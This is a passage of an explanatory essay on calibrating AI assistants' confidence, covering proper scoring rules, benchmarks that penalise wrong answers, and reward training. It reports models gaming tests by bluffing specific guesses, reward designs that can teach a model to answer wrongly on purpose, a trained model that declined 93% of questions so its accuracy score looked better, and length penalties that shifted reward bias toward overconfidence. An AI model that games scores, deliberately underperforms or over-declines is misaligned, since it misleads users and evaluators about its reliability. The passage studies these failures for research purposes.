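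Preference training can also make the samples agree more than they should. Suppose that before this training the model gives 1887 in 45% of its answers, and that the reward model scores that year 0.2 points above the others. With β at 0.1, the formula from earlier multiplies the odds of 1887 by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The share of answers that give 1887 rises to 86%, even though the training added no information about the station.

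Poelitz and colleagues found this unhelpful kind of agreement in GPT-4.1. It gave its chosen piece an average probability of 97% but was right only 53% of the time, so asking it again would usually have produced the same move. They didn't test a version from before preference training, so its overconfidence may have another cause. When they separately asked GPT-4.1 to divide its belief among the pieces, its average confidence fell to 55%, close to its real accuracy. In the FermiEval test described earlier, however, GPT-4o-mini's internal probabilities gave better coverage than the ranges it wrote. Neither method was better in both tests, so a developer has to test both on the kind of question users ask.

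The biggest difference from weather forecasting is that many answers never get checked. A forecaster who gives a range for Saturday's temperature finds out on Saturday whether it was wide enough. To check the answer about the station, someone would have to visit an archive and report back. Developers can calibrate models on tests like SimpleQA, but these consist of questions for which somebody has already found a reliable answer, and users often need help with questions that don't have one.

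Plans are even harder to summarize. If a user asks how to renovate a kitchen, 20 replies will contain 20 different plans, and no range covers most of them the way a decade can cover most of a set of dates. The assistant can still compare the parts that share a scale, such as the total cost or the number of weeks.

### A reply people can use

An assistant that has done this work could answer the question about the station like this: "My best estimate is 1887, and the station very probably opened in the 1880s. I haven't found a record of the opening, and the dates I have for the line don't establish the year. A local newspaper from that decade would probably give it." The reply gives a best estimate, a range, the main reason for the uncertainty and a way to reduce it.

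The same pattern works for practical questions. For the kitchen, the assistant might say "about ten weeks, but anywhere from eight to sixteen, mostly because of the wait for a permit", and suggest asking the permit office how long applications are taking. The user can then plan around ten weeks, avoid inviting guests for week eleven, and find out within a day which end of the range is more likely.

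There is some evidence for the separate parts. People in the advice experiments by Gaertig and Simmons were at least as willing to follow a best guess given with a range as one given alone. Many of the users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what a confidence score was based on. But none of these studies tested all four parts together. A long reply also takes longer to read, and a question about the capital of France doesn't need four sentences. The pattern is worth the extra length when a different value within the range would change what the user does.

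The reason for the uncertainty is the riskiest part, because a model can invent a reason as easily as a date. An assistant that hasn't searched for anything shouldn't mention records it "found". It can more safely state its own assumptions, such as "Assuming you mean the present station", but models rarely do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, some questions left out details needed to identify their subject. Models that answered anyway were wrong 52% of the time, and they first stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing in only 5.7% of cases.

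The leading developers' written policies support much of this pattern. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, "1887" with no hedge is the best reply if right and the worst if wrong.

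A ranking of confident and hedged answers doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging. If a confident right answer scores 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −1, the model should hedge whenever it is less than about 71% sure. If a confident wrong answer scores −3 instead, the threshold rises to about 93%, although the ranking is the same. The ranking also doesn't clearly cover an answer like "in the 1880s", which could count as a confident right answer or, as on SimpleQA, as no answer.

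Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also rules out creating false impressions through misleading implications. A bare "1887" would break this rule, since readers will assume there is good evidence for the year. The constitution also asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want, which supports mentioning the newspaper.

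It also treats deliberate vagueness as a failure of honesty when the aim is to avoid controversy or placate people. By the same logic, "in the 1880s" is honest if the model has no good grounds for a particular year, but evasive if it has good grounds for 1887 and gives only the decade to avoid being wrong. Neither document can produce the behaviour it describes unless training rewards it, and a reward model that gives lower scores to phrases like "my best estimate" will push the assistant back towards giving the year alone.

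## Scoring rules that make an honest answer the best answer

Developers can write a policy that tells an assistant to admit doubt, but they also judge models by their test scores, and guessing raises the score on most tests. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 questions on a 100-question test and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it declines to answer the other 40, but it would score 68 on average if it guessed, because the test deducts no points for the 32 wrong answers.

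*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why assistants still invent facts. It compares models to students who bluff in exams, and notes that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". Nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each reply from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains invented facts.

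Test scores influence models because developers use them to choose training data and methods. Some tests also supply training questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. During training on these problems, a reply without the right number gets no reward, so answering "I don't know" scores no better than making up a number.

Accuracy alone can rank two models in the wrong order. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, which declined far more questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) retested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, telling both always to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had trailed only because it declined questions that o4-mini guessed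 at.

### A stated price for mistakes

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put the scoring rule in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*). A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it should decline. One that is 80% sure expects 0.2 and should answer. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties to discourage guessing.

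The proposal also allows for answers between an exact answer and no answer. Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful response that it is at least *t* sure of. For the courthouse, that would be the decade at a threshold of 0.5 and the century at 0.75 or 0.9. In their tests, however, they sort replies only into right, wrong and declined.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and declines if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors but lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and helped the other three models too.

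Most of that benefit came from having a penalty at all. When the researchers deducted the same point without telling the models, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly helped GPT-5 without the safeguard, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models declined more often at higher thresholds, but not often enough. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

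### Do models follow the rule?

A model may decline more often without responding to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it.

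These models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, gave it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model given a probability of 70% should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04, so they barely used the probabilities even when given them. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so this may be partly a weakness of small models.

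A developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software withhold an answer when the model's estimated confidence is below the threshold. Moon found that this worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when the confidence estimates had been adjusted on the same kind of question. When the estimates had been adjusted on one trivia set and used on another, it did worse than the line at a threshold of 0.75.

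Another objection is that users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents without telling the products how they will be scored. An error loses 4 points, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. This measures how a product behaves for ordinary users, but the testers have to choose the 80% threshold for them, and a pub quiz contestant and a pharmacist would choose different thresholds.

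Penalties can also make a model too cautious. On the general-knowledge test in *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. The paper recommends that models tell users where to find reliable information when they decline to answer. That would partly address Wei Xing's warning that users would leave an assistant that often said "I don't know", since they would still get something useful.

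### What test makers have changed

Some tests, including the AA-Omniscience index, now penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, although the instructions told models to answer only if they were confident. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and come fourth.

The best score in that first round was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. On a revised version with the easiest questions removed, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Much of the improvement comes from knowledge, since Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and Claude 4.1 Opus got 36%. Fable 5.2's score and accuracy imply that it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, is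 far more cautious and answers wrongly on only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right.

Developers also report such scores. Anthropic writes that its model Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, which makes its net score slightly lower. Measured by accuracy alone, this would have looked like an improvement.

Penalties for wrong answers still count for little in the overall rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the company's main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong answers. Several of the index's other tests are pass or fail. Outside the index, a test of legal work gives no credit for any task in which the model invents something important.

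The way the index combines its two AA-Omniscience figures can also reward a model for declining questions it could answer correctly. The index measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines the other 90. Its wrong answers are 120 out of 210, or 57%. If it then answers ten of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy rises by one point, but its wrong answers are now 120 out of 200, or 60%. With these weights, its index score falls slightly. The test's own net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, doesn't have this flaw.

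### Scores that reward honest odds

A threshold test shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below one level. Weather forecasters needed a way to score probabilities, because a forecast of a "70% chance of rain" is neither right nor wrong on a particular day. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed scoring such a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better.

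Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If they say so, the expected score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If they say 100% to sound more decisive, their Brier score is 0 when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, for an expected average of 0.30. Saying 50% to play safe gives 0.25, and saying 70% gives 0.21, the best of the three because lower scores are better. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and says *q* expects a score of *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the weather is. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when the forecast is honest (*q* = *p*). This makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*, like the CRPS used to train some AI weather models.

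Small changes to the formula can make a dishonest answer score better. If the score were the plain gap instead of its square, an honest forecast of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42, while saying 100% would receive only 0.30. Forecasters would then do best by rounding every forecast above 50% up to 100%.

When Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein examined this problem in 1967, they used "hedging" to mean reporting odds you don't believe in order to get a better score, which is different from adding "I'm not sure" to a sentence. A proper score removes that reason to misreport, but forecasters may have others. The commercial forecasters who changed 50% to 40% or 60% were trying to please viewers, and a Brier score would have discouraged them only if they had cared more about the score than about their audience.

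### Scoring a range

Statisticians grade ranges with the *interval score*, which starts with the width of the range. If the true value falls outside, the score adds the distance from that value to the nearer end of the range, multiplied by 2 / (1 − level), where the level is how often the range should contain the true value. For a 90% range, the multiplier is 20.

Suppose a user asks what a new kitchen will cost, and the cost turns out to be 28 thousand pounds.

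| Reply, in thousands of pounds | Width | Added for missing | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "21 to 31" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "10 to 60" | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| "25" | 0 | 20 × 3 | 60 |
| "24 to 25" | 1 | 20 × 3 | 61 |

The score penalises both a uselessly wide range and a falsely precise one. The multiplier determines how wide the best range is. Raising the top of a range by one thousand adds 1 to its width, but takes 20 off the penalty for missing if the true cost is at least one thousand above the old top. Raising the top therefore improves the score on average as long as the chance of a higher cost is more than about 1 in 20. The same holds for lowering the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side, as an honest 90% range should.

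Yaniv and Foster's measure of accuracy, which divides the error by the width of the range, also penalizes narrow ranges that miss. But a forecaster could bring it close to zero by making every range very wide, so Yaniv and Foster needed a separate measure of informativeness. The interval score combines accuracy and informativeness in a single number.

### Paying for the right grain

Answers that name a year, decade or century need a different kind of score, because a user may value a coarse answer, but less than an exact one. Suppose a correct year is worth 1 point, a correct decade 0.5 and a correct century 0.1. With the courthouse odds from earlier (20%, 60% and 95%), the best answer depends on how false answers are scored.

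| Answer | Rater can't check and pays for any answer | Rater pays only for true answers | Errors also cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Decade | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Century | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.045 |

A rater who can't check answers always gives the year the highest score, however weak the evidence behind it. If only true answers earn points, the decade is the best answer. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the century is best, though barely better than "I don't know". The penalty therefore has to match the user's needs. With these point values, the decade is best if the penalty is below about 0.59 points, the century is best between 0.59 and 1.9, and "I don't know" is best above that.

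Real raters catch some errors and miss others. If they give full credit for errors they miss and none for errors they catch, they would have to catch about 83% of errors before naming the decade scored better than naming the year. If they also deduct 1 point for each error they catch, catching half is enough. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues caught far too few errors in ordinary replies for either scheme to stop a model from naming a year.

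Few tests reward coarse answers, and AA-Omniscience comes closest to doing so. One of its questions is about the heat content of coke, a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and the test counts "25" as partially correct, which neither adds nor subtracts a point. A model that is 40% sure of 24.8 would score −0.2 on average by giving that figure and 0 by rounding it. Rounding therefore scores better than a bad guess but the same as not answering, even though many users would be happy with the rounded answer.

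### Training models on proper scores

Developers can use the same scores as rewards. In ordinary training on questions with checkable answers, a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence after each answer and subtracted the Brier score from its reward. If the model states confidence *q*, it gets 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

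A model does not gain by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. That would get a perfect Brier score but a total of 0, while a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right has an expected total of p². For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected total of 0.09 if it gives its best answer and reports 30% confidence.

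The two parts of the reward need careful weighting. If the Brier part counted double, the same honest attempt would score −0.12 on average, and the trick would win whenever the model was less than 50% sure. Damani and colleagues also show that the logarithmic score, another proper rule, can't simply replace the Brier score. It gives log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Added to a 1-point reward for being right, it would give the honest attempt an average of −0.31.

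The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error |
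|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Both kinds of training raised accuracy on HotpotQA by about the same amount. The model trained only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence on almost every question. The model trained with the Brier score stated confidence that closely matched its accuracy. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were right also had a low calibration error, 7 points, but using it means running two models.

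Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score and avoided the trick in another way. After their model, Llama 3 8B, answered a trivia question, they fixed the answer and trained only the confidence it stated next, from 0 to 10, so the model couldn't gain by answering badly. They compare the task to betting, since a higher confidence wins more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. Before training, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 35 points. They report that training improved its calibration substantially, including on kinds of questions it hadn't trained on.

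Damani and colleagues warned that badly designed rewards could teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this can happen on real question sets. When the rewards allowed it, models could learn to do this on some questions, while rewards that ruled it out remained effective. They also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to err in the direction the reward punished less. A developer might want a medical assistant to err towards underconfidence.

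Tan and colleagues also prove that these rewards are closely related to the threshold tests. A model that states 60% confidence in effect answers at every threshold below 60% and declines at every threshold above it. Adding up its scores over all thresholds t, each weighted by 2 × (1 − t), gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training on that reward therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once. Moon more directly trained a small model to follow thresholds stated in the question. The model didn't follow new thresholds consistently, and it stopped declining when Moon added one line to the instructions.

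Other researchers have extended the Brier reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons toward an answer. *Escaping the Mode* trains models to give several possible answers, each with its own confidence, and applies a Brier score to the whole set. This is the closest of these methods to a weather ensemble. If asked about the railway station, such a model might reply "1887, 45%; 1889, 25%; 1884, 15%", and the score would reward it for accurate probabilities.

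None of these rewards trains a model to choose how exact to be. HotpotQA's grader accepts only the expected wording, so for the courthouse a well-trained model would say "1927, 20% confident", which is honest but names only one of the decade's ten years. If the grader accepted any true answer, the expected reward of p² would be 0.04 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.90 for the century, so the model would learn to be as vague as possible. Multiplying the reward by the payment for each grain would fix this. The year would then earn 0.04, the decade 0.18 and the century 0.09, so the model would do best to name the decade and say it was 60% sure.

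### The need for a known answer

All of these methods, except the one with a rater who can't check the answer, require someone to know the truth. HotpotQA comes with an answer key, but ordinary conversations don't, so the developer has nothing to compare "60%" with.

An answer key can also be wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites a check of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that found errors in about 6.5% of its questions and in 57% of those on virology. A proper score trains a model to predict whether its answer will match the key, so a model with perfect virology answers would learn to report too little confidence in them. When there is no simple key, developers often use another language model as the grader. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

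*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) estimates a model's internal confidence from how much its answers agree with each other, which can partly substitute for an answer key. Agreement can't fully replace a key because matching answers can all be wrong, and the researchers still had another model judge accuracy during training.

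A kitchen renovation plan has no answer key, but an AI developer could score its cost and time estimates if the user reported back after the work was finished. The developer would still have to guess how much a mistake mattered. An estimate that is two weeks short may be a nuisance to one family and a serious problem for another that has to move out during the work.

For now, developers can train on questions with known answers and hope the habit carries over to others. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that it only partly does. Their model's calibration error was 3 points on the kind of question it had trained on and 21 points on other kinds, even though those also had short answers that a program or another model could check.

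## Repairing the reward model, and how repairs fail

For requests without an answer key, such as a renovation plan or a short history of a courthouse, developers have to rely on a reward model. Researchers have tried to correct its bias against doubt, add a separate score for facts, and penalise long replies. These repairs often have side effects, some of which would not show up in the tests developers normally run.

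### Correcting the bias towards confidence

Leng and colleagues showed that reward models favour replies with high confidence scores. They also tried two fixes, neither of which needs an answer key.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers took pairs of replies that raters had already compared and made two copies of each reply, one with a high confidence score and one with a low one. They then trained the reward model to favour the confident copy of the chosen reply and the unconfident copy of the rejected one. For each pair, the penalty is

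−log σ(chosen with high − chosen with low) − log σ(rejected with low − rejected with high)

where each bracket holds the gap between two rewards, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model that adds one point for high confidence to every reply has a penalty of 1.63. If it adds the point to chosen replies but subtracts it from rejected ones, the penalty falls to 0.63.

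The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the assistant trains. The software removes the confidence score from the reply, scores the rest, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1 here. If a reply scores one point above the average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For a reply one point below the average, the signs reverse.

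The table shows the calibration error of Llama 3 8B, in percentage points, when it answered without explaining its reasoning.

| Questions | Standard training | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Common sense | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Professional knowledge | 41 | 38 | 33 |
| School mathematics | 88 | 84 | 80 |

Accuracy and scores on two tests of conversation changed little. The improvement came from correcting the reward, because asking for confidence scores during training without the correction made calibration worse, raising the error on common-sense questions from 17 to 22 points.

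However, the models mostly became less confident overall, and their confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones much better. After standard training, a right answer to a common-sense question had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half (chance is 50%). The figure was 56% with PPO-M and 58% with PPO-C. On school mathematics, though, PPO-M raised it from 50% to 57%. These scores would still give little help to a user who wants to know which answers to check.

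The PPO-C formula also encourages models to state extreme confidence levels. Because the bonus changes linearly with stated confidence, a model gets the largest expected bonus by saying 100% when its score is likely to be above average and 0% when it is likely to be below. Forecasters face the same problem when their scoring rule uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference.

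A deeper problem is that both methods treat a well-liked reply as correct. If raters chose "1927" over "the 1920s" for the courthouse because it was more exact, PPO-M would train the reward model to favor high confidence in "1927".

Fein and colleagues corrected ordinary hedges instead of numerical scores, and they did it without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and its last layer converts these into a score. The researchers collected activations for answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and for the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one, gave them a "hedging" direction, *p*. They then removed that direction from the activations *h* of any new reply:

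corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far the reply lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. At α = 1, the component is removed entirely, so the last layer can no longer use it to lower a reply's score.

With this correction, all five reward models more often scored hedged wrong answers above direct wrong ones, and hedged correct answers lost fewer comparisons. Most encouragingly, the models still usually favoured the direct version when they had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, but now usually favoured the hedged version when they had ranked the wrong answer higher. This suggests that the reward models had some information about which questions they found hard, but that a general penalty for hedging had hidden it. Their average accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

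The correction can also remove too much. In the test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, full removal roughly doubled one model's correlation between label and correctness, from 0.18 to 0.39. But for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had started with the best correlation, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing half as much left it at 0.35. A developer would need to find the right strength for each reward model, using some questions with known answers.

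Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the hedging correction, so their results don't show how often such an assistant would hedge or whether it would hedge in the right places. The method also doesn't work for every bias. When they tried to remove the reward models' tendency to favour agreement with the user, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

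### Paying for supported claims

A reward model that doesn't penalize hedging still can't verify whether the courthouse was finished in 1927, so some developers add a fact-checker to the reward. FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) was an early attempt to do this for a general-purpose assistant.

FLAME grew out of the finding that a model can learn to invent details by imitating a better-informed one. It first separates requests that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, the model trains on answers it wrote before any fine-tuning, because these are less likely to contain facts it doesn't know. For other requests, it trains on answers written by people.

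Preference training then uses two sets of comparisons. One ranks replies by how well they follow the request, and the other ranks replies to factual requests by the share of their claims that a checker can support with retrieved text. If two replies differ too much in how well they follow the request, FLAME leaves them out of the factual set, so that the model doesn't learn to be accurate but unhelpful.

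Biographies by Llama 2 70B averaged 24.6 correct and 35.0 false claims after standard training, and 25.9 correct and 28.5 false claims after FLAME. An AI judge found the two models' replies to general requests about equally helpful. When the researchers trained the model on only the factual comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning, it made 23.9 false claims but only 19.8 correct ones, and the judge preferred its replies to the standard model's only 41% of the time. Asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one. A cure for false precision should do the same, adjusting the amount of detail to what the model knows.

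FLAME ranks its replies before training starts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead checked each new reply as the model trained. Their software splits a reply into claims and searches the web for evidence on each one. If *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that the evidence supports, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the reply beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

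The reward has three parts, for precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. An AI judge decides whether the reply is better than the original model's. A reply in the wrong format scores −1.

Rewarding precision alone can teach a model to say very little. Suppose one history of the courthouse contains two safe claims, both true, and another contains 20 claims, of which 16 are true. The first is 100% precise and the second 80%, so the first earns the higher reward, although the second gives the reader eight times as many facts. Dividing the number of true claims by the total number of claims plus 1 reverses the ranking, with the first scoring 2/3, or 0.67, and the second 16/21, or 0.76.

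Relevance matters because a model can also earn points with facts that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration lawyer and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They tested different combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the results over six sets of questions.

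| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per reply | Judge preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Precision | 70% | 30.0 | 44% |
| Precision and detail | 75% | 38.3 | 37% |
| Precision and relevance | 68% | 29.0 | 54% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67% | 32.8 | 52% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67% | 44.2 | 46% |

The precision reward did not make replies less detailed here, probably because of the extra 1 in its formula. But the judge rated the replies lower, and adding a reward for detail lowered the ratings further, because the model filled its answers with true general statements. For their main results, the researchers rewarded only precision and relevance.

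Even this reward doesn't account for how specific a claim is. It counts "finished in 1927" and "finished in the twentieth century" as one claim each. The second is far more likely to be true, so the precision part favours it. Only the relevance judge would mark the answer down for being too vague, and AI judges often favour vague replies.

### What happened when others rebuilt the methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods for making models more factual, including FLAME and the method of Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They first tried to reproduce each method in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce any of them.

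FLAME came fairly close. Its biographies were again more accurate than those from standard training, though by 2.6 points rather than the published 5.6. But the AI judge preferred its replies to the standard model's only 38% of the time, down from 51% in the original study. The rebuild used a newer judge and had to replace reward models that the original team never released, which may explain part of the difference.

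KnowRL, a method for short questions, shows that a score can improve while the model gets worse. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, similar to the rise its developers reported, but this measure counts only the questions the model answers. The share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

The KnowRL reward partly explains why the model ended up declining almost everything in several rebuilds, though not in one that followed the published recipe more closely. The reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher on this part of the reward whenever *p* is below two thirds.

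To compare the methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each one and gave every resulting model the same tests. These are some of the results.

| Model | Supported claims per biography | Precision in biographies | SimpleQA questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 | 35% | 81% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 34% | 85% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34% | 81% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28% | 82% |
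| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34% | 41% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37% | 0% |

None of the methods significantly beat the starting model overall, but two showed statistically significant gains on biographies after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. FAITH had the highest precision because its "biographies" were about three words long, too short to be useful. FactGRPO's combined score for precision and coverage rose slightly, from 0.325 to 0.342.

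Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over facts. For example, KnowRL's answers to open requests became longer and less precise. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's replies highest only because the others failed its format check. That reward also rises as a model adds true but irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies. But training may not have caused those claims, since the biographies contained an average of 1.4 of them before training and 1.1 after.

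Some of the damage also came before the reward had any effect. FactGRPO answered 53% of SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 15% for the starting model, so it was guessing much more often. But its guessing had already risen to about that level after the first stage of training, in which it imitated example answers. FAITH's biographies had also shrunk to three words at that stage, because its examples were short answers to quiz-style questions.

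The comparison is limited because the researchers trained each method once, on a small model, and changed only a small set of added weights. FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published training, so the result doesn't refute the 23-point gain that Chen and colleagues reported. It does show that the gain is hard to reproduce with little compute.

Automatic fact-checkers also make mistakes that could distort training. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The checker would mark a correct date that appears only in a town archive as unsupported, just as it would an invented one. A model trained on this reward could learn to avoid true statements that are hard to find online.

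### How a length penalty can move the problem

Developers often penalise long replies because reward models have tended to favour them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a recent reward model and took off 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments). They repeated each version four times.

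| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | Accuracy on open trivia questions | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened replies as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on open questions. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

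The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell. Higher confidence accounted for only 4 of those 19 points. The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. Results also varied across the four runs with the largest penalty, with a 95% range of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*. Training still tries to raise the score after one feature is removed from the reward, so it can push harder on another feature that the reward model favours. Shorter replies, for example, have less room for hedges, which reward models already tend to penalise.

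Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of stored replies, checking whether it ranks the better ones higher and whether its scores still depend on reply length. Researchers have proved that no test of this kind can reliably show whether a bias has been removed or has moved elsewhere.

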